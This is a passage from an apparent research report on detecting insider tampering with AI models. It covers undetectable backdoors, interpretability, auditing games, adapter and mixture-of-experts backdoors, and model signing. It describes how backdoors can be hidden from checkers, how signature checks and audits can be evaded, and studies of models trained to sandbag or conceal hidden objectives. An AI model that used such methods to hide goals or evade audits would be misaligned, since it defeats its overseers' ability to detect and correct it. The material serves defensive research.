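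Banerjee gives five reasons why secret loyalties should be easier to defend against than misalignment, meaning harmful goals that a model acquires without anyone planting them:

- Defenders who know how attackers install a loyalty can install some themselves and study the signs.
- Attackers will probably direct AI research agents to do the work, so developers can look for suspicious instructions in their chat logs.
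- One principal is unlikely to have compromised every company, so models from different companies can check each other.
- A company that catches an attacker can stop that person from trying again.
- There are few plausible principals, perhaps 25 of high priority, or 500 to 2,000 including technical staff at the leading companies.

The level 4 results support the last of these. Asking 30 direct questions about each of 25 principals would take only 750 answers and would probably have exposed all three main models. This approach is fragile, though, since the same questions almost never worked on the diluted models. Lamerton and Roger also warn that testing every combination of principal and activating condition with an automated auditor would cost too much.

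These advantages are real but have little bearing on editability, because all five apply whether the attacker poisons data or edits weights. Banerjee also calls the first one a weak claim, and cryptographers have found an exception to it by designing backdoors that stay hidden even from defenders who know exactly how the attacker plants them.

### What "undetectable" means

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* gave the term a precise meaning in 2022. It compares an honest training procedure with a dishonest one that produces both a model and a secret key. Anyone with the key can alter any input slightly and so change the model's answer. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test *D* satisfies

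|P(*D* flags a backdoored model) − P(*D* flags an honest model)| ≤ ε

where *ε* is close to zero. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The formula means that the test's detection rate can barely differ from its false positive rate. If half of all models had the backdoor, nobody could tell which were which more than ½ + ε/2 of the time.

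A backdoor is black-box undetectable if tests that can only send the model inputs and read its outputs cannot detect it. It is white-box undetectable if tests that read all the weights cannot detect it either. Honest training uses random numbers, so two honest runs produce different weights, and the changes a white-box undetectable backdoor makes to the weights cannot be told apart from that variation.

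### What the proofs cover

The black-box construction from 2022 works for any classifier. It adds a check for a digital signature that only the key holder can produce. Someone who read the weights might well notice the check, but still could not find an input that would trigger it. Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, built a version for image classifiers in which the check runs alongside the network.

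The white-box construction in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* needs much less access. It applies to networks with one hidden layer whose first weights are random and stay fixed during training. The attacker follows the prescribed algorithm, uses the prescribed data, and tampers only with the random numbers. Telling the altered numbers from honest ones would be as hard as solving certain lattice problems that cryptographers rely on to protect data against quantum computers. But anyone who sees an input before and after the attacker alters it to trigger the backdoor can work out the key.

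Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, found another weakness in that construction: people without the key can manipulate the model at least as strongly. In July 2026 they published one for deeper networks that avoids this problem. It again changes only the random numbers in the first layer, which turns *n* input numbers into a smaller number *m*. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the bound on detection is

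ε ≈ √(m/n)

With 10,000 inputs and 100 outputs, *ε* is about 0.1, so when half the models are backdoored, a checker would be right at most about 55 per cent of the time, however much computing power it had. The backdoor's key is a pattern that turns any input into a very different one that the network treats as nearly the same. This could help someone get past a system that screens images, for example.

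Two papers from May 2026 deal with changes to networks that have already been trained. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) proves a white-box result for ordinary image classifiers. The attack adds a faint pattern to some of the weights and covers it with random noise. Finding the pattern would require solving sparse PCA, the problem of spotting slightly increased variation along an unknown direction that involves only a few coordinates. Three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12 on the backdoored models, where zero is no better than guessing. The attack lowered accuracy by between 1.5 and 8.5 percentage points on one standard image dataset.

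Their proof compares the backdoored model with a clean model with the same kind of noise added. Eggen and colleagues object that such noisy weights do not arise naturally. This matters especially for detecting tampering, because a developer that never adds noise to finished models could treat the noise as a sign of it. Choudhary and colleagues anticipate the objection, arguing that a sound detector should not reject a model that works properly and contains no planted trigger. That is reasonable for a customer who wants a safe model, but a developer looking for unauthorised changes would want to know about the noise too.

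Eggen and colleagues' method does not need the noise. They conjecture, but have not proved, that a checker without a clean copy cannot tell their altered layer from one that training produced, because nobody can yet describe mathematically what trained weights normally look like.

| Construction | Networks it covers | What the attacker controls | What hiding depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check (2022) | Any classifier | The model's structure and weights | One-way functions exist, and the checker cannot read the weights |
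| Random features (2022) | One hidden layer, with fixed random first weights | The random numbers | Hard lattice problems, or a hard problem about graphs in a second version |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Trained image classifiers | Weights in the fully connected layers | Hardness of sparse PCA, and a noisy model as the standard of comparison |
| Eggen and colleagues | Trained image classifiers | One layer near the output | A conjecture, and a checker with no clean copy |
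| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep feedforward networks with a fixed random first layer, later layers that roughly preserve distances, and whole-number inputs | The first layer's random numbers | No assumption about the checker's computing power |

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and nearly all of modern cryptography assumes that such functions exist.

### Why poisoned labels cannot hide as well

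All of these constructions require the attacker to control the weights or the random numbers. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who can only poison data cannot get the same kind of protection. The proof concerns the rule that decides which inputs count as triggers, and it assumes that this rule affects the model only through the labels on training examples, such as which inputs are paired with the harmful answer.

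If an attacker can install a rule by training a model on *m* labelled examples, then the training procedure is a method for learning that rule. A defender with *m* labelled examples of their own can run the same procedure and get the same result. If no efficient method can learn the rule, the attacker's training cannot learn it either, and the backdoor fails.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using two kinds of secret rule about lists of numbers. The easy kind depended on one position in the list. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's models applied it correctly 86 to 94 per cent of the time, and the defender's reconstructions were right 85 to 93 per cent of the time. The hard kind combined all the positions in a way that resembles a cryptographic problem. On this kind, the attacker's models and the defender's reconstructions were both right about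 50 per cent of the time, no better than guessing, even though the attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples.

The theorem assumes the defender has thousands of inputs labelled as triggers or non-triggers, which a developer is unlikely to have before an attack. Kaneko also tried getting the labels from an existing tool that searches a backdoored model for triggers. This worked as well as having the true labels when the trigger was one or two required phrases, took more examples for three to eight phrases, and mostly failed for ten. The theorem is also about reconstructing the trigger rule, which is different from noticing that a backdoor exists.

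Even so, it conflicts with Banerjee and Aarne's ranking. In theory, the best-hidden backdoors come from tampering with weights or randomness, while backdoors planted through labels have no cryptographic protection. Poisoning may still be the greater danger in practice, because more people can do it and developers often cannot tell what a model has learned from their data.

### Whether the proofs reach production language models

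None of these constructions requires a model designed to be editable, so hiding a backdoor doesn't depend on editability, at least in the networks that the proofs cover. A developer that gave up all editing tools would still be exposed to the constructions that tamper with random numbers, because those don't involve editing a trained model.

Those networks do not include the language models that companies deploy. Companies train the early layers of these models instead of leaving them random, and *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* leaves open whether its white-box backdoors could survive further training. Nobody has shown that a transformer's attention layers meet Bogdanov and colleagues' condition on distances. The two papers from May 2026 tested only image classifiers.

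Two earlier results do concern language models, but neither would hide a backdoor in a normal one. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a construction that relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs to hide how they work. The construction is far too inefficient to use, and even the honest models would have to contain scrambled circuits. Eggen and colleagues describe the other, which builds cryptographic circuits into a transformer's weights. No efficient attacker can trigger this backdoor without the key, but it is not white-box undetectable.

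Subtracting a trusted earlier version of the model would reveal the changes described in the two May papers. It would not reveal tampering with the initial random numbers, because that happens before the first checkpoint exists. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* suggests having several servers generate the numbers jointly, so that they are truly random if at least one server is honest. A developer would have to arrange this before training began.

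## Whether interpretable and modular models are easier to sabotage covertly

Eggen and colleagues expect their backdoor to stay hidden because nobody can yet describe what trained weights normally look like. An interpretable model is built or trained so that people can say what its parts compute, which would provide some of that description. A modular model keeps its functions in separable parts. Both properties should make a model easier to correct, but a model can have either property without the other. An adapter, for example, can be removed cleanly even if nobody can say what it computes.

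### Training a model to be readable

Ordinary language models are hard to interpret partly because each neuron has many connections and takes part in unrelated computations. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) removed most of these connections. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights during training, and in the sparsest models only about 1 in 1,000 was nonzero by the end.

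The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether a piece of text in the code should end with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of neurons and connections, called a circuit, that could still do the task when everything else was frozen at its average activity. These circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. Disabling only the parts in a circuit severely damaged performance on its task, so the rest of the model had no good substitute for them.

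The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. Two neurons in the first feed-forward layer detect an opening mark and its kind, and an attention head in a later layer copies the kind to the end of the text. The main components of this circuit have only 41 connections to the whole network, so a person could check all of them.

Models this readable need 100 to 1,000 times the computing power of dense models with similar ability, according to a figure cited in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they doubt that such models will ever match the most capable ones. Interpreting a circuit by hand took a researcher about a day.

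Twenty circuits leave most of a model unexplained, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, started from single weights. They set one weight to zero, recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. To test the rule, they switched the weight back on only where the rule applied:

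recovery = (L_off − L_rule) / (L_off − L_full)

The three *L* terms are the model's average prediction error with the weight off everywhere, on only where the rule applies, and on everywhere. If switching the weight off everywhere raises the error by 0.010, and switching it back on only where the rule applies removes 0.008 of that increase, recovery is 0.8. A weight passed if its recovery was at least 0.75 and if switching it on everywhere except where the rule applied recovered no more than 0.25. Because a rule that always applies explains nothing, the rule also had to cover no more than half of the text.

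| Model | Passed on the text used to write the rule (%) | Passed on new text (%) | Passed reliably across ten new texts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse code model from Gao and colleagues | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse model trained on children's stories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense model trained on the same stories | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m, a dense general model | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The percentages refer to sampled nonzero weights in the feed-forward layers. By the strictest measure, a much larger share of weights have dependable descriptions in the sparse models than in the dense ones, but 85 per cent of the nonzero weights in the best sparse model still have none. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim could explain about a quarter of the weights with the largest effect on predictions.

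### What each side gains from a readable model

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that plants the same change in an interpretable language model and a matched opaque one, then compares how often checkers find it. Such a test looks feasible, since the two story models in the table share an architecture. For now, the arguments on either side are inferences from how the models work.

Interpretability makes it easier for an insider to find where to edit a model. Choosing which layer to edit with ROME at first required causal tracing and thousands of model runs. Somebody who wanted a sparse model to mishandle quotation marks could look up the nine connections involved and change one. Understanding a circuit may even make an edit unnecessary. Another circuit that Gao and colleagues studied tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the text so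 far. They reasoned that a long list would dilute the average, and the model did close long nested lists incorrectly. The same inputs also fooled dense models of similar ability. An insider who finds a weakness like this can exploit it later without altering the model.

With an interpretable model, the checker has a description of what each part should do, and an inserted part would not match it. The simplest check is to count the nonzero entries in a weight matrix, each of which is a connection. If a matrix has 64 million entries and 1 in 1,000 is nonzero, it has 64,000 connections. A ROME edit would normally make nearly all 64 million entries nonzero, and a program could detect that without an earlier copy of the model. An insider who knew this would instead change the strength of existing connections or swap a few of them. The checker would then have to notice that a known circuit had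 gained a connection or that a weight no longer matched its description.

An insider could tamper with weights in the unexplained 85 per cent. A backdoor there would be especially hard to find, because the procedure in the table measures what a weight does on ordinary text. A weight that matters only when the trigger is present would seem to do almost nothing, like many weights that nobody has tampered with. A developer could delete every weight with no measurable effect, which might remove a dormant backdoor along with some rarely needed knowledge.

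On balance, a fully explained model should be harder to sabotage covertly, because the checker could account for every connection and the insider could not hide an extra one. A partly explained model offers less protection, because the insider needs to understand only one circuit while the checker needs to understand all of them. Existing sparse models are partly explained and far smaller than the models companies deploy.

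Yan and colleagues offer a way to get some of this readability from an ordinary model. They approximate a dense matrix by the product of two sparse ones:

W ≈ AB

Each column of *A*, paired with the matching row of *B*, forms a rank-one path that reads from a few places and writes to a few others. A checker can switch off one path and see what changes. The method worked on single matrices in models with up to 27 billion weights and, after some further tuning, on all the attention and feed-forward matrices of GPT-2 Small at once.

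The approximation is a weakness for tamper detection. The standard version of the method is most accurate on inputs that arise when the model processes a sample of ordinary text, and it allows larger errors on other inputs. A backdoor responds to inputs that ordinary text does not contain, so it could be missing from the approximation while remaining in the model. Yan and colleagues also have a version that uses no sample and treats all input directions alike. Someone checking for tampering would probably prefer that version, or would at least examine whatever the approximation leaves out.

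### Explanations that an attacker can shape

The closest experiments to the missing comparison used image classifiers designed to make their decisions interpretable. In one design, each decision is explained with prototypes, which are parts of training images that resemble parts of the new image. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) planted backdoors in a prototype-based classifier that predicts whether skin lesions are malignant. They assumed the attacker had full access to the model and could influence its data and training.

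With a simple backdoor, one of the displayed prototypes highlighted the trigger, so someone reading the explanation could have noticed it. With a disguised backdoor, the classifier gave the attacker's answer alongside its original explanation. A third kind of backdoor changed the explanation so that it appeared to justify the wrong answer. In a separate experiment, Baniecki and Biecek replaced the prototypes of a bird classifier with parts of cars. This made its displayed reasons meaningless, but it still identified species with 85 per cent accuracy.

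Another readable design, the concept bottleneck model, first predicts named features, such as beak length, and then classifies the image from them. *CAT* (2024) describes backdoors that work through the named features while the model still performs well on clean images. Knowing the trigger can help defenders remove a backdoor. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that researchers who already knew the trigger found the internal direction that carries a backdoor and used it to remove the backdoor.

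These classifiers put a readable layer on top of an unreadable network, and the disguised attacks exploit the gap between the two. The gap is smaller in a weight-sparse transformer because the connections in its circuits are the computation itself. But the written descriptions of those circuits are separate files, so an insider who could edit a description to match an altered circuit would defeat a check that compares the two.

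### Audits with and without access to the internals

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues that auditors should generally be able to examine a model's internals. Testing from outside can only show that a failure exists, by finding an input that causes it, while understanding the internal computations can also provide evidence that a failure is absent. Later experiments have supported this argument less than one might expect.

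In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit its scoring system instead of doing what its developers wanted, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then tried to identify the hidden objective without being told what it was. Three of them succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). One model and four teams are too few to show which tools were responsible for the successes, and people who have learned the answer cannot repeat the exercise.

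The UK AI Security Institute ran a harder auditing game in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). A model sandbags when it performs worse on a test than it could. A red team fine-tuned five models. Two hid their abilities unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were honest but had acquired distracting habits. A blue team had 160 hours to tell them apart using transcripts, prompts and probes (simple classifiers that read a model's activations).

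The blue team classified one of the five models correctly. It wrongly flagged all three honest models and missed one of the two sandbagging ones. The probes correctly pointed to deception in one sandbagging model, but they also falsely flagged harmless habits such as double negatives. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, the team classified two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct answer restored the full ability of both sandbagging models, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so it was more useful for removing sandbagging than for detecting it.

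This result is relevant to insiders because the red team also controlled the honest models. An employee who can contribute to several models could give the clean ones odd but harmless behaviors, wearing out investigators with false alarms.

*AuditBench* replaced the human teams with an AI investigator that could repeat its audits. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, including a quiet preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, in 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, and trained the models not to confess. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with a model, received one additional tool at a time, and made ten guesses at the end of each audit.

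| Tool added to ordinary chat | Audits that found the behaviour (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing many prompts | 58.0 |
| Writing the user's side of the conversation, with the same help | 53.2 |
| Continuing from a chosen opening, with the same help | 51.6 |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3 |

The tool in the last row is the only one in the table that uses the model's internals, and the investigator did worse with it. Other internal tools helped on some models. Five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that were trained on documents describing the behaviour and given the milder kind of training against confession. The same tools lowered the rate by about 4 points on models given the stronger kind. An insider would presumably choose the training that is hardest to audit.

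Good evidence did not always lead to a correct conclusion. One tool, a sparse autoencoder, breaks activations into features with short written labels. For a model taught to write solutions that only pass particular tests, it displayed features about the inputs and outputs of programming problems, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles. For another model with a planted hostility to AI regulation, the same tool raised detections from 1 of 16 audits to 8 of 16, while two of the prompting tools reached 15 of 16.

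Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, separated what a tool reveals from what a checker could learn by simply asking. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. Some models explained the rule truthfully, some gave no explanation, and some confidently described a different rule. An agent saw ten decisions and had to predict others. The most that an internal tool can add to its accuracy is

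gain ≤ √(I / 2)

where *I* is the information, in units called nats, that the tool's output carries about the next decision beyond everything the agent already knows. At 0.02 nats, the gain can be at most 10 percentage points. If the model has already explained itself fully, *I* is zero and so is the gain.

In the experiments, asking models to explain their answers worked as well as any internal tool when the models were truthful. When explanations were missing or false, methods that measure how strongly each input affects the answer added 3 to 5 points. Sparse autoencoders, circuit tracing and a method that reads the model's intermediate predictions gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that these tools mostly reflected which facts were in the prompt and gave little information about which ones decided the answer.

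That makes the model's own words important evidence, but an insider can train a model to withhold that evidence. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found that black-box audits of planted biases succeeded mainly when the model's written reasoning mentioned the bias (a correlation of 0.79).

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested auditing tools on behaviours that arise naturally rather than planted ones. An agent had to predict whether a change to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. Three tools that read activations, all useful in earlier audits of planted behaviour, did not improve its predictions. Their outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but one tool's output named that part as the cause in only 0.6 per cent of the relevant cases. A November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, also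 reports no clear gains for auditing agents from one of these tools, the activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

Planted behaviours are the right test for tampering, so the results of Karvonen and colleagues are weaker evidence here than those from *AuditBench*. Karvonen and colleagues' results would be more relevant if an insider mixed the change into broad training, because the change would then come to resemble an ordinary trait of the model.

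Access to the weights can still help a checker. In tests by Zeng and colleagues, each of the language models that audited whole checkpoints caught more than half of the Lazarus backdoors, with very few false alarms. *AuditBench* gave its investigator ready-made tools that read or steer activations, but no trusted earlier version of the model to compare with. How much access helps seems to depend on whether the checker can do its own calculations on the weights, especially when it is looking for a direct edit.

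An insider could also tamper with the auditing tools. An activation oracle is a trained model, a sparse autoencoder has its own weights, and a language model usually writes the labels for the autoencoder's features. Altering any of these might cause an audit to miss a problem, without any change to the model under test. Developers therefore need to keep trusted copies of their auditing tools and restrict who can change them, as they would for the model.

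### Adapters as places to hide or find tampering

An adapter is modular in a literal sense, because it is a separate file. LoRA leaves a weight matrix *W* unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If *W* has 4,000 rows and 16,000 columns and the adapter has rank 16, then *B* is 4,000 by 16 and *A* is 16 by 16,000. Together they hold 320,000 numbers, 0.5% of the 64 million in *W*. A checker can hash the adapter, test the model with and without it, and remove it to restore the old model exactly.

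The same separation helps an insider, who can replace one small adapter file without changing the base model, so a check of the base model's hash would still pass. The developer needs to record which adapters belong to a release, and in what combination, because changing that list also changes the model. Once someone merges an adapter into the base weights, the separate file no longer affects the model, but subtracting the old weights from the merged ones would still recover a difference of rank 16 or less, apart from rounding.

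*AuditBench* unintentionally shows how keeping a model's modifications separate could help a checker. It used one adapter to plant each hidden behaviour and another to train the model not to confess it, then added the two together. Models with only the first adapter often admitted the behaviour when asked. A checker who had the adapters as separate files could therefore have removed the second and asked the model, though a careful insider would not leave them separate.

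Several groups have tried to find backdoored adapters from their weights. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, assumed an attacker who uploads a poisoned adapter to a public site and does not know about the detector. They summarised each adapter by 20 numbers, five for each of four attention matrices in one layer. One of the five is the strongest component's share of the total:

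E = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σᵣ)

*E* is about 6 per cent when 16 components are equally strong, and approaches 100 per cent when a single rank-one change dominates. The idea is that linking one trigger to one response requires less varied changes than learning a general skill. For each of three model families, the researchers trained a detector on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters, and it made no mistakes when tested on 50 new clean and 50 new poisoned ones.

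With only 50 clean adapters per family, the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent. The test also used the same two types of trigger as the training. The clean adapters taught broad skills such as following instructions or solving maths problems, and Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues did not test any that correct a single fact. Such an adapter might have a concentrated pattern even if it is honest, which gives developers that frequently edit their models a further reason for caution.

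*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) shows that such a detector can work well on one model and much less well on another. An attacker who controlled the training data added 25 poisoned examples to 546 clean ones, which was enough to make a small security classifier pass every malicious prompt that contained the trigger. On a model with 1.5 billion weights, a statistic measuring how unevenly the adapter changed different matrices separated poisoned adapters from clean ones perfectly. On a 7-billion-weight model from the same family, its score fell to 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The random starting point of training affected the statistic more than the poisoning did.

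Running the model worked better. Lelle placed a varied set of phrases in front of test prompts and measured how often the answer changed. Thresholds chosen on the small model also worked on the larger one and on a model from another family. Even when none of the phrases resembled the trigger, the test caught 83 to 87 per cent of the poisoned adapters with no false alarms. It did worse against a different trigger made of common English words, and one of its two measures failed completely. Bulut's reviewer, too, caught backdoored adapters only when given results from running the model.

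Current language models cannot replace a purpose-built detector by reading an adapter's numbers. When Goworek and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra choose between a backdoored adapter and a harmless one, it did no better than chance. It chose correctly in 13 of 32 cases at one reasoning setting and 17 of 32 at a higher one, and it never identified what the backdoor did.

Astra did better when the malicious adapter affected every conversation, for example by making the model lie all the time. It was right in 23 of these 32 cases, which luck alone would produce about once in 100 tries. However, the researchers trained only two malicious and two harmless personas, so the 32 cases reuse the same few pairs. A behaviour that is always present is also the easiest to find by chatting with the model.

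### Experts and other built-in modules

Many large models contain parts that look like modules. A mixture-of-experts model replaces each feed-forward layer with a set of smaller networks, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token:

output = α₁E₁(x) + α₂E₂(x) + … + αₙEₙ(x)

Here *x* is the incoming vector, each *E* is an expert, and each *α* is the weight the router gives that expert, which is zero for experts it does not choose. *Leveraging Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models for Efficient Language Adaptation* (2026) describes a typical case, with 64 experts in each layer and 8 used for each token. Using only a few experts at a time saves computing power, but some experts' weights may hardly be used during a test. *BadMoE* (2025) shows that experts seldom used in ordinary tasks can hold backdoors.

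Suppose the router picks a certain expert for one token in 10 million. A test of a million tokens would miss that expert about 90 per cent of the time. But the tester can count how often each expert ran and list those that were never used, much as software engineers track which lines of code their tests execute. The tester can't make such a list for a dense model. The tester could also force text through an unused expert, though that text might not contain the expert's trigger.

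However, experts rarely correspond to functions a person would recognise. Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, tested this on Command A+, a model with 218 billion weights. They picked a group of 16 experts that the router favoured for each of six subjects (mathematics, code, general knowledge, Arabic, Chinese and Spanish), then switched off one group at a time. A group counted as a module if switching it off harmed performance on its own subject much more than switching off a random group would, and harmed performance on any other subject at most a third as much.

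Only the Arabic group passed reliably. Removing it raised the model's uncertainty about the next token of Arabic text roughly sixfold and affected English much less. Spanish passed on one collection of text and failed on another. Mathematics looked separate when the researchers measured the probability the model gave to correct solutions, but not when they had it solve problems. According to *EMO* (2026), part of the explanation is that experts in standard models often specialise in low-level patterns such as prepositions and punctuation.

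A checker therefore cannot treat the code expert's effects as suspicious just because they extend beyond code. When Salomone and colleagues switched off up to 32 of the experts that all subjects share, the score on a broad knowledge test fell by only about 11 points, with no sudden collapse. This redundancy would help a developer disable a suspect expert in an emergency. It may also help an insider, because damage to one expert's intended function might not show up in the scores.

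Developers can train models to separate knowledge of different subjects more cleanly. *EMO* describes a mixture-of-experts model in which a small set of experts can handle one field almost as well as the full model. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, added a small module for each sensitive subject, such as virology or cybersecurity, so that a developer could switch off dangerous knowledge for most users. They updated each module only on text about its subject or, at random, on general text.

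A model's skill score was the share of a standard model's training needed to reach the same prediction error. In a trial on children's stories, the model scored 0.99 on one topic with its module on and 0.61 on a topic whose module was off. The lower score was close to the 0.65 of a separate model that had never seen stories on that topic. The pattern held in models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, and switching off a module removed knowledge more durably than trying to erase it after training.

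A design like this gives a checker a stated boundary to test, which the experts in an ordinary mixture-of-experts model do not provide. If turning off the virology module changes the model's behaviour in accounting, something is wrong. The design would also limit the reach of a direct edit to the module, since deployments that leave the module out would not have the edit.

Poisoned training data would be harder to contain. In their experiment with virology and other sensitive subjects, Roland and colleagues let about half of the batches on those subjects also update the shared weights, because the modules learned better that way. A backdoor hidden in virology papers could therefore end up partly in the shared weights and still work when the module is turned off. They did not test this, and nobody else appears to have either.

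## What signing and provenance records can prove about an edit

Examining a model's behaviour or weights does not always show whether someone has tampered with it. Signatures and records of a model's provenance, meaning where it came from and what people have done to it, offer another kind of evidence. They concern who produced a file and whether anyone has changed it since, so they are as useful for an opaque model as for a readable one.

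### How developers sign a model

A digital signature depends on a pair of keys. The signer produces the signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Linux distributions have signed their software for decades, according to Nesbitt's *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (2026). A tool for signing AI models reached version 1.0 in April 2025, as Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) announced in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*. It comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, and works like this:

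1. The tool hashes every file in the model, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens.
2. It lists the file names and their hashes in a manifest.
3. The developer signs the manifest.
4. A public log stores the signature and details of the signer.
5. Whoever loads the model checks the signature, hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest.

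*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format in which one signature covers the whole manifest. If each file had its own signature, people could combine signed files from different versions of a model, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends signing a model as soon as it exists and checking it just before it loads into memory. It also suggests hashing very large files in portions.

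Anyone who stole a long-lived private key could sign models in the developer's name, so the tool defaults to Sigstore, an open-source signing service that avoids such keys. As Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains, the signer logs in and receives a certificate that ties a new key to their account, or to the automated job that trained the model. The certificate expires after about ten minutes, and the signer discards the key. People who check the signature later can use its entry in Sigstore's log to confirm that it was made during those ten minutes. Developers who manage their own keys can sign without the log.

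### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with access to a particular key or account signed the manifest and that the files have not changed since, but not that the files were right when they were signed. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing is for the bad days*, makes this point about bare hashes, and sees signatures and build records as the remedy because they show where a file came from. That works well against an outsider who swaps a file, but less well when the person tampering is entitled to produce it.

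Suppose a developer finishes training a model on Monday, signs it on Wednesday and deploys it on Friday. An insider wants to make it give a false answer about one person.

If an insider edits a model's weights after the model is signed, a later check against that signature will fail, however precise the edit is, because the altered file has a different hash. In a Red Hat demonstration, deleting the configuration file from a signed copy of IBM's Granite model caused the verification tool to report a signature mismatch. The check protects users only if the serving system runs it and refuses to load a model that fails.

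If an insider edits a model's weights before the signing tool hashes the file, the signature will still be valid. CoSAI warns about this gap and recommends signing the model at the end of training and again at publication. If the file was edited between the two signings and the edit is still there at the second, comparing the hashes would reveal that the file had changed. An approved correction would also change the hash, so somebody still has to find out why the hashes differ.

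An insider authorised to sign can make the edit and then sign the result, and every later check will pass. The log records the account and the time, which gives investigators a lead if the edit is ever discovered, but nothing in the entry looks suspicious. Requiring a second person's signature would make this harder.

Sigstore presents the log as a way to stop a rogue insider from releasing models as if the company had signed them. This is plausible if the insider has no right to sign and somebody monitors the log for unexpected entries. It does not apply to an insider whose job includes signing.

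An attack on Ultralytics, a Python package for computer vision, shows that attestations, which are signed statements about where a file came from, can miss tampering that goes through the official release process. The package's releases carried attestations. In December 2024, according to Nesbitt, the first malicious releases came out of the project's own release process with valid attestations. The attackers uploaded a later batch with a leaked access token, and those releases had no attestations. The missing attestations helped investigators tell the two batches apart, but a user who checked attestations would have accepted the first batch. An insider would normally have access to the official process.

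A signature can even identify the wrong person. On 3 December 2026 the security company Chainguard disclosed a flaw in Sigstore that let anyone with one stolen login token keep producing valid signatures indefinitely after the ten-minute certificate had expired. The maintainers had fixed it on 22 November, the day they received the report, according to Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048*. A signature proves only which account was used, so an engineer accused on that basis might be innocent.

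### Adoption in 2026

Signing is standard on some sites that distribute models. CoSAI reports that NVIDIA has signed every model it has published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, using the OpenSSF format and signing each version separately. OpenSSF describes a prototype for Google's site Kaggle that signs models automatically as their authors upload them. A signature made at upload would not reveal an edit made before upload at the company that built the model, because it can only reveal later changes.

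Nobody seems to have published a 2026 figure for how many models are signed on Hugging Face, a much larger site. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that only 67 per cent of the models there had a model card, a page that describes the model and is a far simpler record than a signature. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) notes that people who redistribute models can falsify these cards.

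All of these figures concern published models. Whether companies sign their internal checkpoints matters more for insider tampering, but there appears to be no public data on this. Banerjee and Aarne recommend defences including tamper-proof logs and auditable records of training data, and judge these defences significantly underdeveloped.

### A signed chain of changes

Any edit to a model file changes its hash, whether the edit is honest or dishonest. If a developer signs a release and then corrects 500 facts in it, the signature no longer matches the model the developer serves. The developer needs to sign the model again after every edit and keep a record linking each version to the one before.

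CoSAI calls this signature chaining and places it one level above basic signing. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose standard is best known for recording the history of images and video, offers a way to write such a record. Its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* treats the base model and the new dataset as the "ingredients" of a fine-tuned model or an adapter. A developer can also record each checkpoint, with the previous checkpoint and the training data as its ingredients.

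The guidance covers fine-tuning but not direct edits. Extending it to them is an inference, but a simple one. Each record could be

rᵢ = H(rᵢ₋₁, cᵢ, eᵢ, bᵢ)

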